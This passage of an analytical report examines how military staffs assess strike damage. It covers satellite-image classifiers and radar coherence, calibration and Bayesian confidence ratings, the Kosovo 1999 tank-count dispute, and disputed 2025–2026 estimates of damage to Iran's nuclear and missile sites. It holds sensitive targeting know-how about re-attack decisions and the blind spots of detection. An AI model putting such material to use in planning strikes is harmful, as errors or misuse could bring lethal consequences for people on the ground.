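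Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities lets one very confident classifier outweigh two less confident ones. If the three probabilities for "intact" are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02, their average is 0.51, so averaging would give "intact". But their product is 0.011, while the product for "damaged" (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.98) is 0.039, so the plug-in outputs "damaged".

| Test on xBD | Models alone | With the plug-in |
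|---|---|---|
| Damaged building moved among intact ones: still labelled damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Intact building moved among damaged ones: labelled damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Real damaged buildings among intact ones: detected | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Real intact buildings among damaged ones: labelled intact | 57–78% | 68–80% |

The plug-in takes little compute to train and slightly improved overall macro-F1 for all nine models. But the benefit was modest in the third row, which matters most for a precise strike, and three models became slightly worse at detecting real isolated damage. Most of the improvement came from removing false damage reports in damaged streets.

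If an air force destroyed 100 buildings, each in an otherwise intact street, and the rates from xBD carried over, the software with the plug-in would report about 59 to 66 of them as damaged. The other 34 to 41 could lead to re-attack recommendations. In a heavily bombed compound, the software would tend instead to report intact buildings as damaged, so an untouched workshop could drop off the target list because everything around it is in ruins. The BRIGHT models, which use radar, did even worse at finding isolated damage. They detected only 8 to 12 percent of isolated damaged buildings, and the plug-in did not help.

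An analyst who has the coordinates of one strike can look at the building. The shortcut is more dangerous when there are hundreds of strikes and the software determines which images an analyst opens. Guo and colleagues leave tests on conflict damage to future work, so the effect for real strikes could be larger or smaller than these figures.

### Radar coherence

Radar offers another way to detect change, one that uses more than the brightness of the image. A radar echo has a strength and a phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. The satellite records both for each pixel as one complex number, s. Stephenson, Köhne and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series*, give the standard formula for coherence, which measures how similar the echoes from two dates are:

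γ = |⟨s₁ s̄₂⟩| / √(⟨|s₁|²⟩ ⟨|s₂|²⟩)

The angle brackets stand for an average over neighbouring pixels. The bar reverses the sign of the second phase, so the product contains the phase difference. Dividing by the square root removes the effect of overall strength, and γ always lies between 0 and 1.

If four neighbouring pixels have equally strong echoes and their phases all shift by the same amount, the products point in the same direction and γ is 1. If three phases stay the same and the fourth shifts by half a cycle, the fourth product cancels one of the others and γ falls to (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. With many pixels and random shifts, γ is close to 0.

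Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, whose data are free, use radar with a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres. If a surface moves 1.4 centimetres away from the satellite, the signal's round trip lengthens by 2.8 centimetres, or half a cycle. The surfaces of a standing concrete building move so little that coherence between radar images stays high for months, but a collapse scatters them and lowers it. Measuring coherence can also reveal damage to walls that an overhead camera would miss.

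But the formula measures any kind of change. Rain, snow, growing plants, ploughing, construction and cars moving in a car park all lower coherence. A staff that treated every drop in coherence as bomb damage would report many strikes that never happened.

Researchers deal with this by comparing each place with its own past. Stephenson and colleagues trained a network on several years of coherence data from before an earthquake, used it to forecast the normal range for each pixel, and flagged values far below that range. TUM's *Satellite based detection of building destruction in war* describes a method that likewise tests each change statistically against normal fluctuation. Such tests reduce false reports from seasonal changes, but they can't distinguish a bombed house from one its owner demolished in the same week.

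### War damage in Ukraine and Gaza

Researchers have used Sentinel-1 to map damage in two recent wars. In both cases they checked their results against labels from UN analysts, who compare high-resolution optical images by eye. The UN's satellite centre, for example, counted 192,812 damaged buildings in Gaza in images from 8 July 2025 (UNOSAT, 2025).

*An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) uses only the strength of the echoes, because the free computing platform the researchers chose can't process phase. For each ten-metre pixel, their program compares a year of echoes from before the invasion with a later three-month period. It summarises each period with figures such as the mean and the spread, and a random forest of 50 decision trees turns these into a probability of damage. The researchers trained it on four areas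 and tested it on 14 others, using only buildings that the UN analysts had classed as severely damaged or destroyed.

With a threshold of 0.5, precision was 67.1 percent and recall 84.6 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.655 increased precision to 90.3 percent but cut recall to 46.5 percent, so the model missed more than half the damaged places. The lower threshold suits an analyst searching for missed damage. Dietrich and colleagues used the higher one, which suits a map of the whole country, to estimate that the first two years of the war had damaged more than 400,000 buildings, or 2.7 percent of those larger than 50 square metres.

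The 90 percent precision would not hold where damage is rarer. The test had roughly two undamaged samples for every damaged one, and at the high threshold the program wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the undamaged ones. In the town of 1,000 buildings with 20 damaged, the same rates would produce about nine correct reports and 26 false ones, a precision of about 26 percent. The national map leaves out buildings that the program had also flagged before the invasion, which removes some false reports. Even so, Dietrich and colleagues say their method can't confirm damage to an individual building.

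*Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War* (Scher and Van Den Hoek, 2025) uses radar coherence to detect damage. It compares each of 61 wartime images with about two dozen pre-war ones and averages the results. The method flags a place if its coherence has fallen by more than a fixed amount and is more than two standard deviations below its pre-war average. After the first year of war, it had flagged 191,263 buildings, 57.9 percent of those on the map. Results can be ready within hours of a satellite pass, whereas the UN surveys took about a month.

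The abstract gives a detection rate of 92.5 percent, but this figure is overall agreement, which also counts correct "undamaged" labels. The method found 86.2 percent of the damage on the UN's list in areas with stable enough echoes, and 74.8 percent when the other areas, mostly farmland with few buildings, are included. It was also weaker at the start, when a military staff would most want an answer. In the suitable areas, it had found only 56 percent of the listed damage by mid-October 2023, compared with 92 percent by September 2024.

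Scher and Van Den Hoek report a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. They measured it by running the method on the same places before the war, when it mistook some new roofs and solar panels for damage. This is a good test for false reports in peacetime, but it doesn't measure how often the method counts an intact building next to a ruin as damaged. Such errors are likely because the coherence pixels are 40 metres apart. A 40-metre square covers 1,600 square metres, while the average building in Gaza covers 160.

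The UN labels have weaknesses too. Nobody checked them on the ground, and when researchers checked such labels in one earthquake zone, they found that the analysts had missed 26.8 percent of the damage. Analysts can also label a building "possible damage" just because damaged buildings surround it, and Scher and Van Den Hoek counted this class as damage in their comparison. A network trained on such labels would learn from the analysts to infer a building's damage from the damage around it.

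In *InSAR+*, Barthelme, Scher and colleagues (2026) combine coherence with other data and look for ways to train models when the exact date of the damage is unknown. This is less of a problem for military staff assessing their own strikes, because they know when they struck.

### Entry holes, buried sites and vehicles

None of the scores above measures performance on entry holes, buried halls or vehicles, and there are reasons to expect worse results for all three.

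A bomb that pierces a roof before exploding may leave a hole about a metre wide. In an image with half-metre pixels, the hole covers four of the 1,600 pixels of a 20-by-20-metre roof. Even if the network computed a damage probability of 1 for those four pixels and 0 for the rest, the average would be 0.0025 and the roof would be labelled "intact". Developers could instead flag any roof with a few strongly changed pixels, but then a new air-conditioning unit might also count as damage.

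The Ukrainian map discards everything outside building outlines, because farmland would otherwise cause many false reports. At a buried site such as Fordow, the entry holes are outside any building outline, so this method would miss them. A different program could look for craters or disturbed soil, but only on the surface.

Building maps don't show vehicles either, and a vehicle missing from the later image may have left rather than been destroyed, like the aircraft in the airfield example. A missile launcher 12 metres long would cover only about one pixel in the radar images of Ukraine. Assessing damage to vehicles requires software that finds objects in the later image and recognises wrecks, which is a different task from comparing roofs.

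Public training data for such targets is scarce. In 2024 Risso and colleagues knew of no open collection of labelled war damage. BRIGHT has since added scenes from armed conflict, but its labels cover only buildings. Armed forces may well hold labelled images of their own strikes, and software trained on those images could do better than the public scores suggest. A commander should ask to see results for the relevant type of target before relying on such software.

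### Damage labels and US doctrine

The labels in xBD, BRIGHT and the UN surveys record only physical damage, the first level of US damage assessment, and only where it is visible from above. They do not cover lost function, recuperation time or the wider target system.

Even for physical damage, datasets define the same labels differently. The UN analysts call a building "destroyed" if they judge that at least half of it has collapsed, whereas in xBD a scorched building can be "destroyed" with its walls still standing. A concrete hangar blackened by fire might therefore count as destroyed in xBD but not in the UN data, and the aircraft inside could be unharmed.

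The software also labels one building at a time, but a US assessment may focus on something smaller, such as the generator room of a radar station, or larger, such as an airfield with 60 buildings.

"Possible damage" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the damage is slight or that the analyst is unsure. A staff needs to record the severity of the damage separately from its confidence in that assessment. It would also have to write down, before the strikes, how each software label translates into the terms of the US instruction *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, and then check that translation against sites its analysts have already assessed by hand.

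## Stating how sure the assessment is

An analyst who reports a bunker as destroyed also has to report how likely that is to be true. The US instruction *Methodology for Combat Assessment* provides three terms for this:

| Term | Chance that the finding is right |
|---|---|
| CONFIRMED | 95 percent or more |
| PROBABLE | 50 to 94 percent |
| POSSIBLE | Under 50 percent |

The bands are wide. PROBABLE covers both findings that are wrong half the time and findings that are wrong about one time in 17. Even CONFIRMED allows some error. If a staff confirmed 1,000 targets as destroyed, each at exactly 95 percent, about 50 of them would still be standing. The staff needs a probability to choose the right term, but the number that a classifier attaches to its label usually isn't a probability.

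### Scores and calibration

A network's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, a step called softmax. This yields positive numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't ensure that nine in ten buildings with a score of 0.9 for "destroyed" are destroyed. Training tends to push the scores too high. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, the main way to lower the loss further is to raise the scores, whether or not the network's accuracy on new images justifies them.

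Calibration means that among all findings with a score of *p*, a share *p* turns out to be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply to satellite and aerial images. They sort the findings into 15 bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|

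Here n_b is the number of findings in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a program labels 200 struck sites, split evenly between two bins. In the first bin, its average score is 0.95 and 80 of the 100 labels are right. In the second, its average score is 0.70 and 65 are right. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't make a program useful. If 75 of 100 targets are destroyed, a program that outputs 0.75 for every target without analysing any images has an ECE of zero. A second program that gives 0.9 to each destroyed target and 0.1 to each of the others has an ECE of 0.10, even though it labels every target correctly. ECE also depends on how one draws the bins. For both reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the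 program's score and the truth (1 for destroyed, 0 for not). A lower Brier score is better, and the first program gets 0.19 while the second gets 0.01.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Developers divide every logit by one number, T, before the softmax, and choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. If the logits are 3 for "destroyed" and 0 for "not destroyed", the score for "destroyed" is 0.95, and setting T to 2 lowers it to 0.82. The label stays the same because dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. Platt scaling also fits an offset, so it can correct a program that favours one label. Isotonic regression maps old scores to new ones with a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data.

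All of these methods depend on the labels. If three of five analysts call a building destroyed, a dataset that stores only the majority view trains the program as if the answer were certain. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) instead compares scores with the whole spread of human labels and finds a gap that temperature scaling doesn't close.

A staff would have to verify 59 randomly chosen CONFIRMED findings, and find no errors, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 20 findings in that top band are wrong. Staffs rarely have that many inspected sites early in a war.

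### Calibration when the images change

Lehmann and colleagues tested how well image networks stay calibrated when image quality drops. They took 16 networks, trained a small classifier on top of each, and ran them on four collections of satellite and aerial scenes. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. On clean images, the networks averaged 84 percent accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34 percent but confidence scores fell much less, so almost every network became overconfident.

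Temperature scaling did not reduce the calibration error under cloud. The developers had fitted T on clean images, as a staff would have to do before a war. For the networks trained on satellite or aerial images, ECE under the middle level of cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. Averaging five classifiers helped a little. A more elaborate statistical classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The networks that were best calibrated on clean images were not the best calibrated under cloud, so a vendor's calibration figures are a poor guide to choosing a program for smoky targets.

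The clouds were synthetic and the task was to recognise types of scene rather than damage, so the exact figures won't apply to bombed buildings. The direction of the effect probably will, since smoke and dust also hide the visual information a classifier uses.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes correcting low and high scores by different amounts and reports lower errors under severe shifts. The method assumes that the order of the scores stays roughly the same when conditions change. That seems doubtful in heavy cloud, where Lehmann and colleagues found that high scores no longer distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones.

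A change in how often strikes succeed is easier to correct for. Suppose developers calibrated a program on sites where half the targets were destroyed, and it gives a 0.80 probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that the target at a new site was destroyed. If the weapon now in use destroys three targets in four, the starting odds are 3 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The staff multiplies 4 by 3 and gets 12 to 1, or 92 percent. This works only if destroyed and intact targets each look the same as they did in the old data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats a change in the images and a change in the share of each class as separate hypotheses because they call for different corrections.

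### What a "destroyed" report means

Many programs give the staff only a label. To turn it into a probability, the staff needs the classifier's error rates and the weapon's record.

Suppose a weapon destroys its target 75 percent of the time. A classifier correctly reports 90 percent of destroyed targets as destroyed, and wrongly reports 20 percent of the others as destroyed. In 1,000 strikes, the weapon destroys 750 targets, and the classifier reports 675 of them as destroyed. It also wrongly reports 50 of the other 250 as destroyed. So 675 of the 725 "destroyed" reports are right, or 93 percent, which makes the finding PROBABLE rather than CONFIRMED.

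Bayes' rule is the same calculation as a formula, with D for "destroyed" and R for the report:

P(D | R) = P(R | D) P(D) / [P(R | D) P(D) + P(R | not D) P(not D)]

P(D) is the prior, the chance that the target was destroyed, as estimated before anyone looks at the report. To reach 95 percent, the staff needs a false-positive rate *f* that satisfies 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.25*f*) = 0.95, so *f* must fall from 20 percent to about 14 percent. Better recognition of destroyed targets wouldn't be enough, because a classifier that found every one but kept the 20 percent false-positive rate would only reach 94 percent.

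The prior matters just as much. Against a hardened target, the same weapon might succeed 30 percent of the time:

| | Prior 75 percent | Prior 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destruction after a "destroyed" report | 93% | 66% |
| Chance of destruction after a "not destroyed" report | 27% | 5% |
| False-positive rate needed for CONFIRMED | 14% | 2% |

A "destroyed" label is therefore least informative for the hardest targets, which are often the ones the commander most wants to know about.

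In the second row, with the better weapon, more than a quarter of the targets reported as surviving have in fact been destroyed. If the classifier recognised only 60 percent of destroyed targets, roughly the rate at which models found isolated damage in xBD, that share would rise to 60 percent, and a target reported as "not destroyed" would more likely than not have been destroyed.

Combining a calibrated score with the weapon's success rate counts the weapon's performance twice, because the score already includes the success rate at the sites used for calibration. A staff that starts with a calibrated score of 93 percent and then applies the weapon's 75 percent success rate arrives at 98 percent.

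### Estimated damage assessment

Sometimes there is no image, for example because cloud covers the site for a week or the target is a hall under a mountain. The staff can then make an estimated damage assessment, which uses what is known about the weapon instead of observation.

The estimate multiplies the chances of each thing that has to go right. If a bomb works 95 percent of the time, lands close enough 88 percent of the time, and causes the required damage 90 percent of the time when it does, the chance of damage is 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.90, or 75 percent. If the aircraft's flight data show that the bomb guided normally and landed close enough, the estimate rises to 90 percent, because only the last step is still uncertain.

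If two bombs each fail a quarter of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent, which gives an estimate of 94 percent. But some causes of failure affect both bombs. If wrong coordinates account for 10 percentage points of the 25 percent failure rate, the second bomb raises the estimate only to about 88 percent.

The method's main weakness is that it can't show when a strike had an unexpected result. Planners use the same weapon data to choose the bomb, so an estimated assessment largely repeats the plan's forecast. If the concrete is thicker than planners assumed, the forecast and the assessment will be wrong by the same amount.

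The instruction's own example labels a 75 percent chance of damage POSSIBLE, although by the percentages in the same instruction it is PROBABLE. The label may describe the quality of the evidence, on the principle that nobody should call damage probable before someone has looked, or it may be a mistake. Either way, a commander can't tell from the word alone which meaning the staff intended. If 40 targets each have a 75 percent chance of damage, about 30 should be damaged. A commander who goes by the percentages and sees 40 entries marked POSSIBLE would expect fewer than 20, and might send aircraft back to targets that no longer need them.

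A staff can avoid this by writing the number and its basis next to the term, for example "75 percent, from weapon data, no imagery".

### Two reports from one image

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply repeatedly with odds. A prior of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. A "destroyed" report is 4.5 times as likely if the target is destroyed as if it survived (90 percent against 20 percent), so it raises the odds to 13.5 to 1, or 93 percent. A second report of the same quality would raise them to about 61 to 1, or 98 percent, and the target would become CONFIRMED.

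This is valid only if the two reports err independently, so that, given the true state of the target, a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. Two reports based on the same image do not meet this condition. If soot on an intact roof misled the classifier, it may well mislead the analyst who looks at the same image an hour later.

Suppose the second reader agrees with a correct "destroyed" report 95 percent of the time and with a false one 80 percent of the time. The second report then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19, instead of 4.5. The odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent, and the target stays PROBABLE.

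Running a second program on the image may not help much either. When Guo and colleagues moved damaged buildings into intact streets, each model they reported on missed at least 77 percent of them. Any two of those models must therefore have had at least 54 percent of the buildings among their shared misses. *DamageArbiter* (2026), a system for judging disaster damage from street-level photographs, accepts any label its two models agree on and uses a third program only when they differ, so it can't catch an error that both models share.

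Dependence between reports is harder to see when they have passed through several offices. A drone crew's sighting may appear in an intelligence summary, an allied message and a briefing slide, and look like three sources. Staff can trace these back to one sighting only if each report records the original observation, including the sensor and the time.

### The tanks of Kosovo

NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo shows how much honest damage counts can differ. Serbian forces hid their armour and set out decoys, and NATO had no troops on the ground to check the results until the bombing was over.

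| Source of the count | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| US military leaders in the last days of the war | Half of 300 tanks |
| General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Around 120 tanks |
| General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, soon afterwards | 110 tanks |
| NATO's reassessment, September 1999 | 93 |
| Wrecks that NATO's team found | 26 |
| The commander of the Serbian forces | 13 tanks |

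Most of these figures appear in Phil Haun's *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019). Haun flew A-10 attack aircraft in the war and later became a dean at the US Naval War College. Shelton's figure comes from a Newsweek report quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*.

For the reassessment, 35 experts visited 429 locations. The Independent gave NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces on tracks:

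- 26 were total losses that the team confirmed on site.
- 67 rested on "multiple sources".
- 19 were duplicate reports of the same hit.
- 9 were decoys.
- 60 were impossible to confirm.

The first two lines add up to the 93. Many accounts call these "tanks", but the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. When Newsweek contrasted 14 tanks with 120, it was therefore probably comparing a count of tanks alone with claims that included some guns. The same magazine's *True Blue* adds that Newsweek had a working draft from a team studying the effects of munitions on whatever equipment remained. The magazine speaks for supporters of the Air Force, but its distinction between tanks and self-propelled guns is sound.

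The main disagreement is over the 67. NATO argued that the Serbs had taken damaged vehicles away for repair or spare parts. The team reached no site sooner than four weeks after the strike, and reached some three months after. In a letter printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a critic replied that air forces had offered this excuse since Normandy in 1944. The critic also quoted the team's view that crews had probably mistaken other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, for tanks or troop carriers.

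An empty site is stronger evidence against a claim when wrecks usually stay where they are. If a claim was 60 percent likely to be true before the visit and nine in ten wrecks remain in place, finding nothing lowers the chance to 13 percent. If only three in ten remain, the chance falls only to 51 percent. For all 93 claims to be true, the Serbs would have had to remove about seven vehicles in ten.

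Haun's return to Kosovo in 2010 offers some support for a high rate. Villagers told him that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away vehicles damaged in one of his strikes, and that a self-propelled gun had burned so completely that nothing was left to remove. He concluded that, of everything he had attacked, the Serbs abandoned only what he hit in the last days. But he visited only six sites, most near main roads, and was checking his own claims.

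The 26 wrecks are a reasonable minimum, and 93 is possible but unproven. The Serbian figure of 13 looks slightly too low, given 14 tank wrecks, unless some of those were derelicts that crews had bombed again. Nobody can now narrow the range much, because the peacekeepers removed the remaining vehicles without a proper forensic examination.

One of Haun's own strikes shows that several clues can point to the same wrong conclusion. On 12 May 1999 he attacked a long metal barn. Intelligence had reported tanks in the village, and muddy tracks led to the barn from freshly dug earth banks of the kind that protect tanks. The day before, a drone had shown Serbian vehicles driving into a similar building. After the bombs hit, yellowish-green smoke rose, as it had from that other building. Haun believed for more than ten years that he had destroyed Serbian armour, until the owners told him that the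 tanks had left the day before the strike and that the barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep.

The clues about the tanks' presence in the village were correct, but they all concerned whether tanks had used the barn, not whether they were still inside. When the tanks left, every clue became misleading at once, so a staff that multiplied together the odds from each clue would have become very sure, wrongly, that the tanks were still there.

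Decoys create a similar problem for image classifiers. In The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, a Yugoslav official described firing missiles, moving the battery and leaving a mock-up in its place for NATO to bomb. A classifier may correctly report the mock-up as destroyed. If one target in five is a decoy, and decoys draw "destroyed" reports as often as real launchers do, the 93 percent from the earlier example becomes a 74 percent chance that the enemy has lost a launcher. Haun thinks it made sense to bomb suspected decoys when weapons were plentiful, but the staff still have to keep decoys out of the count.

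### When the answer is UNKNOWN

NATO was right to keep the 60 strikes it couldn't confirm in a separate category, because counting them as successes or failures would have been guessing.

UNKNOWN is the right answer when the evidence would look the same whether or not the strike had worked. An image of an unbroken mountainside above a bombed tunnel is about as likely in either case, so it leaves the staff's prior estimate essentially unchanged. The entry might then read "UNKNOWN from imagery; 75 percent from weapon data". This differs from rating a target at 50 percent because a good radar image and a good intercept contradict each other. Another look may settle that conflict, but another photograph of the mountain would not help assess the tunnel.

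A program can learn to withhold its label, which researchers call abstention. Usually, the program outputs UNKNOWN and passes the image to an analyst when its calibrated score falls below a threshold, such as 0.9. *DamageArbiter* also computes the entropy, which is highest when all classes have equal scores, and the margin between the two highest scores. Scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 have a margin of only 0.05, so the program should abstain.

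Such thresholds catch low-confidence errors but miss high-confidence ones. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, dropping the least confident tenth of the labels improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as image quality fell. They suggest using the network's internal activity instead to measure how much a new image differs from the training images. One such detector, TARDIS, has been tested on xBD. Whether these detectors lead to better probabilities is still unknown.

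Even a detector of unusual images would miss some cases. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes a degraded input from one that contains less information about the answer. A sharp picture of a new roof over a bombed workshop looks ordinary but doesn't show the damage underneath. Simple rules outside the network can handle much of this. If the target is underground, if cloud or a new cover hides it, or if the image predates the strike, the software should enter UNKNOWN without running the classifier.

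Training data needs the same care. Cioppa and colleagues advise developers not to treat the ambiguous label "possibly damaged" as another level of damage, and mention a proposal to relabel such buildings as intact. Relabelling is cautious for a map of destruction, but it would train a military program to report "intact" for buildings whose condition the annotators couldn't determine.

Buyers should ask for both the share of sites on which the program gives an answer and its accuracy on those sites. A program that answers for 70 of 100 sites and gets 66 right has an accuracy of 94 percent, but the other 30 sites still need an analyst, another sensor or a visit. If the software displays those 30 in the same colour as "not destroyed", staff may bomb them again only because cloud obscured the images.

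## From damaged targets to the purpose of the operation

Analysts can be 95 percent sure that bombs wrecked three parts of a rocket-motor plant and still not know whether the plant can make motors. A functional assessment is meant to determine that, and a target-system assessment then estimates how the loss affects the enemy's missile force as a whole. Both depend on knowing how the enemy's equipment fits together, so analysts who agree about the physical damage can still differ by years in their estimates of how long it will set the enemy back.

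### Functional damage and recuperation time

US staffs record three findings about a damaged target's ability to do its job:

- Functional damage level: how much of the job the target can no longer do.
- Recuperation time: a minimum and a maximum for restoring or replacing that function.
- Task assessment: whether the attack did what the commander asked. The staff enters ACHIEVED, NOT ACHIEVED or UNKNOWN.

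A target can lose all function and the task assessment can still be poor. If the commander wanted a plant idle for two weeks, and it has stopped entirely but will restart in two days, the entry is NOT ACHIEVED.

Take a target with three damaged elements that need 2, 10 and 30 days to repair, and a separate crew working on each. The commander wants the target out of use for 14 days. The result depends on how the elements work together:

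| Arrangement | After 2 days | After 10 days | After 30 days | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One production line that needs all three elements | Nothing | Nothing | Full output | ACHIEVED |
| Three equal production lines that run independently | One third | Two thirds | Full output | NOT ACHIEVED |
| Three tunnel entrances, any one of which can carry all the traffic | Full use | Full use | Full use | NOT ACHIEVED |

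A target's recuperation time is the longest of its elements' repair times if it needs every element, and the shortest if any one will do. Only someone who knows how the plant or the tunnel works can tell these cases apart, because the physical damage could look equally bad in all of them and a program that labels each element "damaged" would give the same output.

A single crew doing the repairs one after another would need 42 days instead of 30. Destroying repair equipment can therefore lengthen recuperation time without further damage to the target itself.

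Uncertainty about each repair also compounds. If each of three elements has an 80 percent chance of working again by day 30, and the repairs are independent, a production line that needs all three has only a 51 percent chance of running by then (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The commander cannot see this uncertainty if the staff reports "30 days" without a range.

The enemy may also replace what it has lost instead of repairing it. A plant that brings in a mobile generator on the first evening has power again, although the bombed substation is still in ruins. Software that monitors only the substation would detect no recovery.

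An entry of ACHIEVED on the day after the strike is a forecast, so the staff has to keep checking until the 14 days are over and change the entry if the line starts early.

### From single targets to a target system

A target-system assessment combines these findings using a model of how the targets depend on one another. Staff list what the system must do, which sites contribute to each function, and where the enemy has spare capacity and stockpiles. They then remove the lost functions from the model and work out what the system can still do, and for how long.

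Counts of destroyed targets are a poor substitute for assessing whether an operation achieved its purpose. If three plants each assemble 40 missiles a month using guidance units from a fourth plant, destroying one assembly plant cuts output from 120 missiles a month to 80, while destroying the guidance plant eventually cuts it to zero. In both cases the attacker has destroyed one of the four sites. But if the enemy has 240 guidance units in store, assembly can continue at full speed for two months after the guidance plant is destroyed, so an assessment in the first week would find no effect on missile output.

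"Half the missile force" is similarly ambiguous. A force with 1,400 missiles and 200 launchers, each firing every second day, can fire 100 missiles a day for two weeks. If it loses half its launchers, it can fire 50 a day for four weeks. If it loses half its missiles, it can fire 100 a day for one week. A commander worried about a single large salvo would prefer to destroy launchers, and one who expects a long war might prefer to destroy missiles.

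Assessing a campaign means comparing its outcome with its purpose. A model of one target system lacks most of the information this requires, even when the assessment of that system is correct. In the earlier example of the troop ships, the enemy airfield might stay closed for the full 72 hours and the air force might be unable to fly, but a missile fired from the coast could still sink a ship. The enemy may also find another way to reach its goals, or give up for reasons that have little to do with the bombing.

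### Recovery estimates for the nuclear sites

Hardly anyone disputed the damage from the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes left holes above the halls at Fordow, and damaged buildings and craters at Isfahan and Natanz. But estimates of the recovery time ranged from months to years.

In the leaked preliminary assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been set back by a matter of months, according to press accounts. On 2 July Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told CBS News that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

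Grossi's and Parnell's estimates are compatible, because Grossi's was for restarting a few machines, which is much less work than restoring the whole programme. The DIA and Parnell disagreed more directly, since both estimated the delay to the programme, but the DIA made its estimate within days, before it could have had much evidence from inside the halls.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities and that Tehran intended to rebuild them, according to Jewish Insider (2026). Neither statement included a recovery time. The war that began in February disrupted any rebuilding under way, so nobody can now compare the estimates with the actual delay.

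In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. President Trump did not address the reasons, but Grey Dynamics' *DIA Director James Adams III* notes that many reports attribute the dismissal to anger over the assessment. If that is right, the dismissal gives analysts a reason to shade their next estimate, which better sensors would not correct.

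### The figures from the 2026 campaign

The United States and Israel bombed Iran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire in early April, and fighting later resumed. Parnell said the American objectives were to destroy Iran's missile arsenal, annihilate its navy, destroy its allied militias abroad and ensure that it could never obtain a nuclear weapon. The sharpest dispute over results was about the missile arsenal.

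In early April, CNN reported that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, citing three people familiar with recent intelligence (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). Lieutenant General James Adams, Kruse's successor at the DIA, testified to Congress on 16 April (The Washington Times, 2026). In May, the New York Times described newer classified assessments in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

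| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Ballistic missile and drone attacks down 90 percent | Launches, compared with the start of the war | Britzky and colleagues |
| 1 April | More than 12,300 targets struck | US attacks | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | About half of launchers intact | Surviving launchers, possibly including buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
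| Early April | 20–25 percent of launchers operational | Israeli count, without buried launchers | Britzky and colleagues |
| Mid-April | Some 13,000 strikes | US attacks | The Washington Times |
| Early May | About 70 percent of mobile launchers | Launchers that Iran still fields | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Early May | About 70 percent of missiles | Share of the pre-war stock | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
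| Early May | About 90 percent of underground missile sites | Sites "partially or fully operational" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

Other reports gave similar figures for the share of launchers that survived. The Washington Post had reported 75 percent a week before the New York Times article, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. A later CNN report, cited in Raw Story's *War leader's rosy Iran testimony just got undercut*, gave two thirds.

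### What the figures counted

The number of targets struck is a measure of performance, and it would be the same if every launcher had survived. The two official counts also use different units, because one target may need several strikes.

The fall in launches is a better measure, and for troops at a Gulf air base it may be the one that matters most. But it doesn't show how many launchers the strikes destroyed. Suppose Iran fired 100 missiles a day at the start and 10 a day later. If half the launchers had survived and kept firing at the old rate, Iran would still have fired 50 a day. For launches to fall to 10, each surviving launcher must have fired only a fifth as often. If 25 percent were still usable, as Israel counted, each must have fired two fifths as often. Either way, destroyed launchers alone can't explain the fall. Crews may have been hiding or without orders, or Iran may have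 been saving missiles. Unlike the loss of a launcher, some of these causes can disappear overnight.

The American and Israeli estimates of surviving Iranian launchers in early April, about 50 percent and 20 to 25 percent, may describe the same situation. Suppose Iran began with 400 launchers, and strikes destroyed 200 and left another 100 undamaged but trapped in collapsed tunnels. The American count would be 200 intact launchers, or 50 percent, and the Israeli count would be 100 usable ones, or 25 percent. According to Ynet's *US intelligence*, the Israeli estimate leaves out buried systems.

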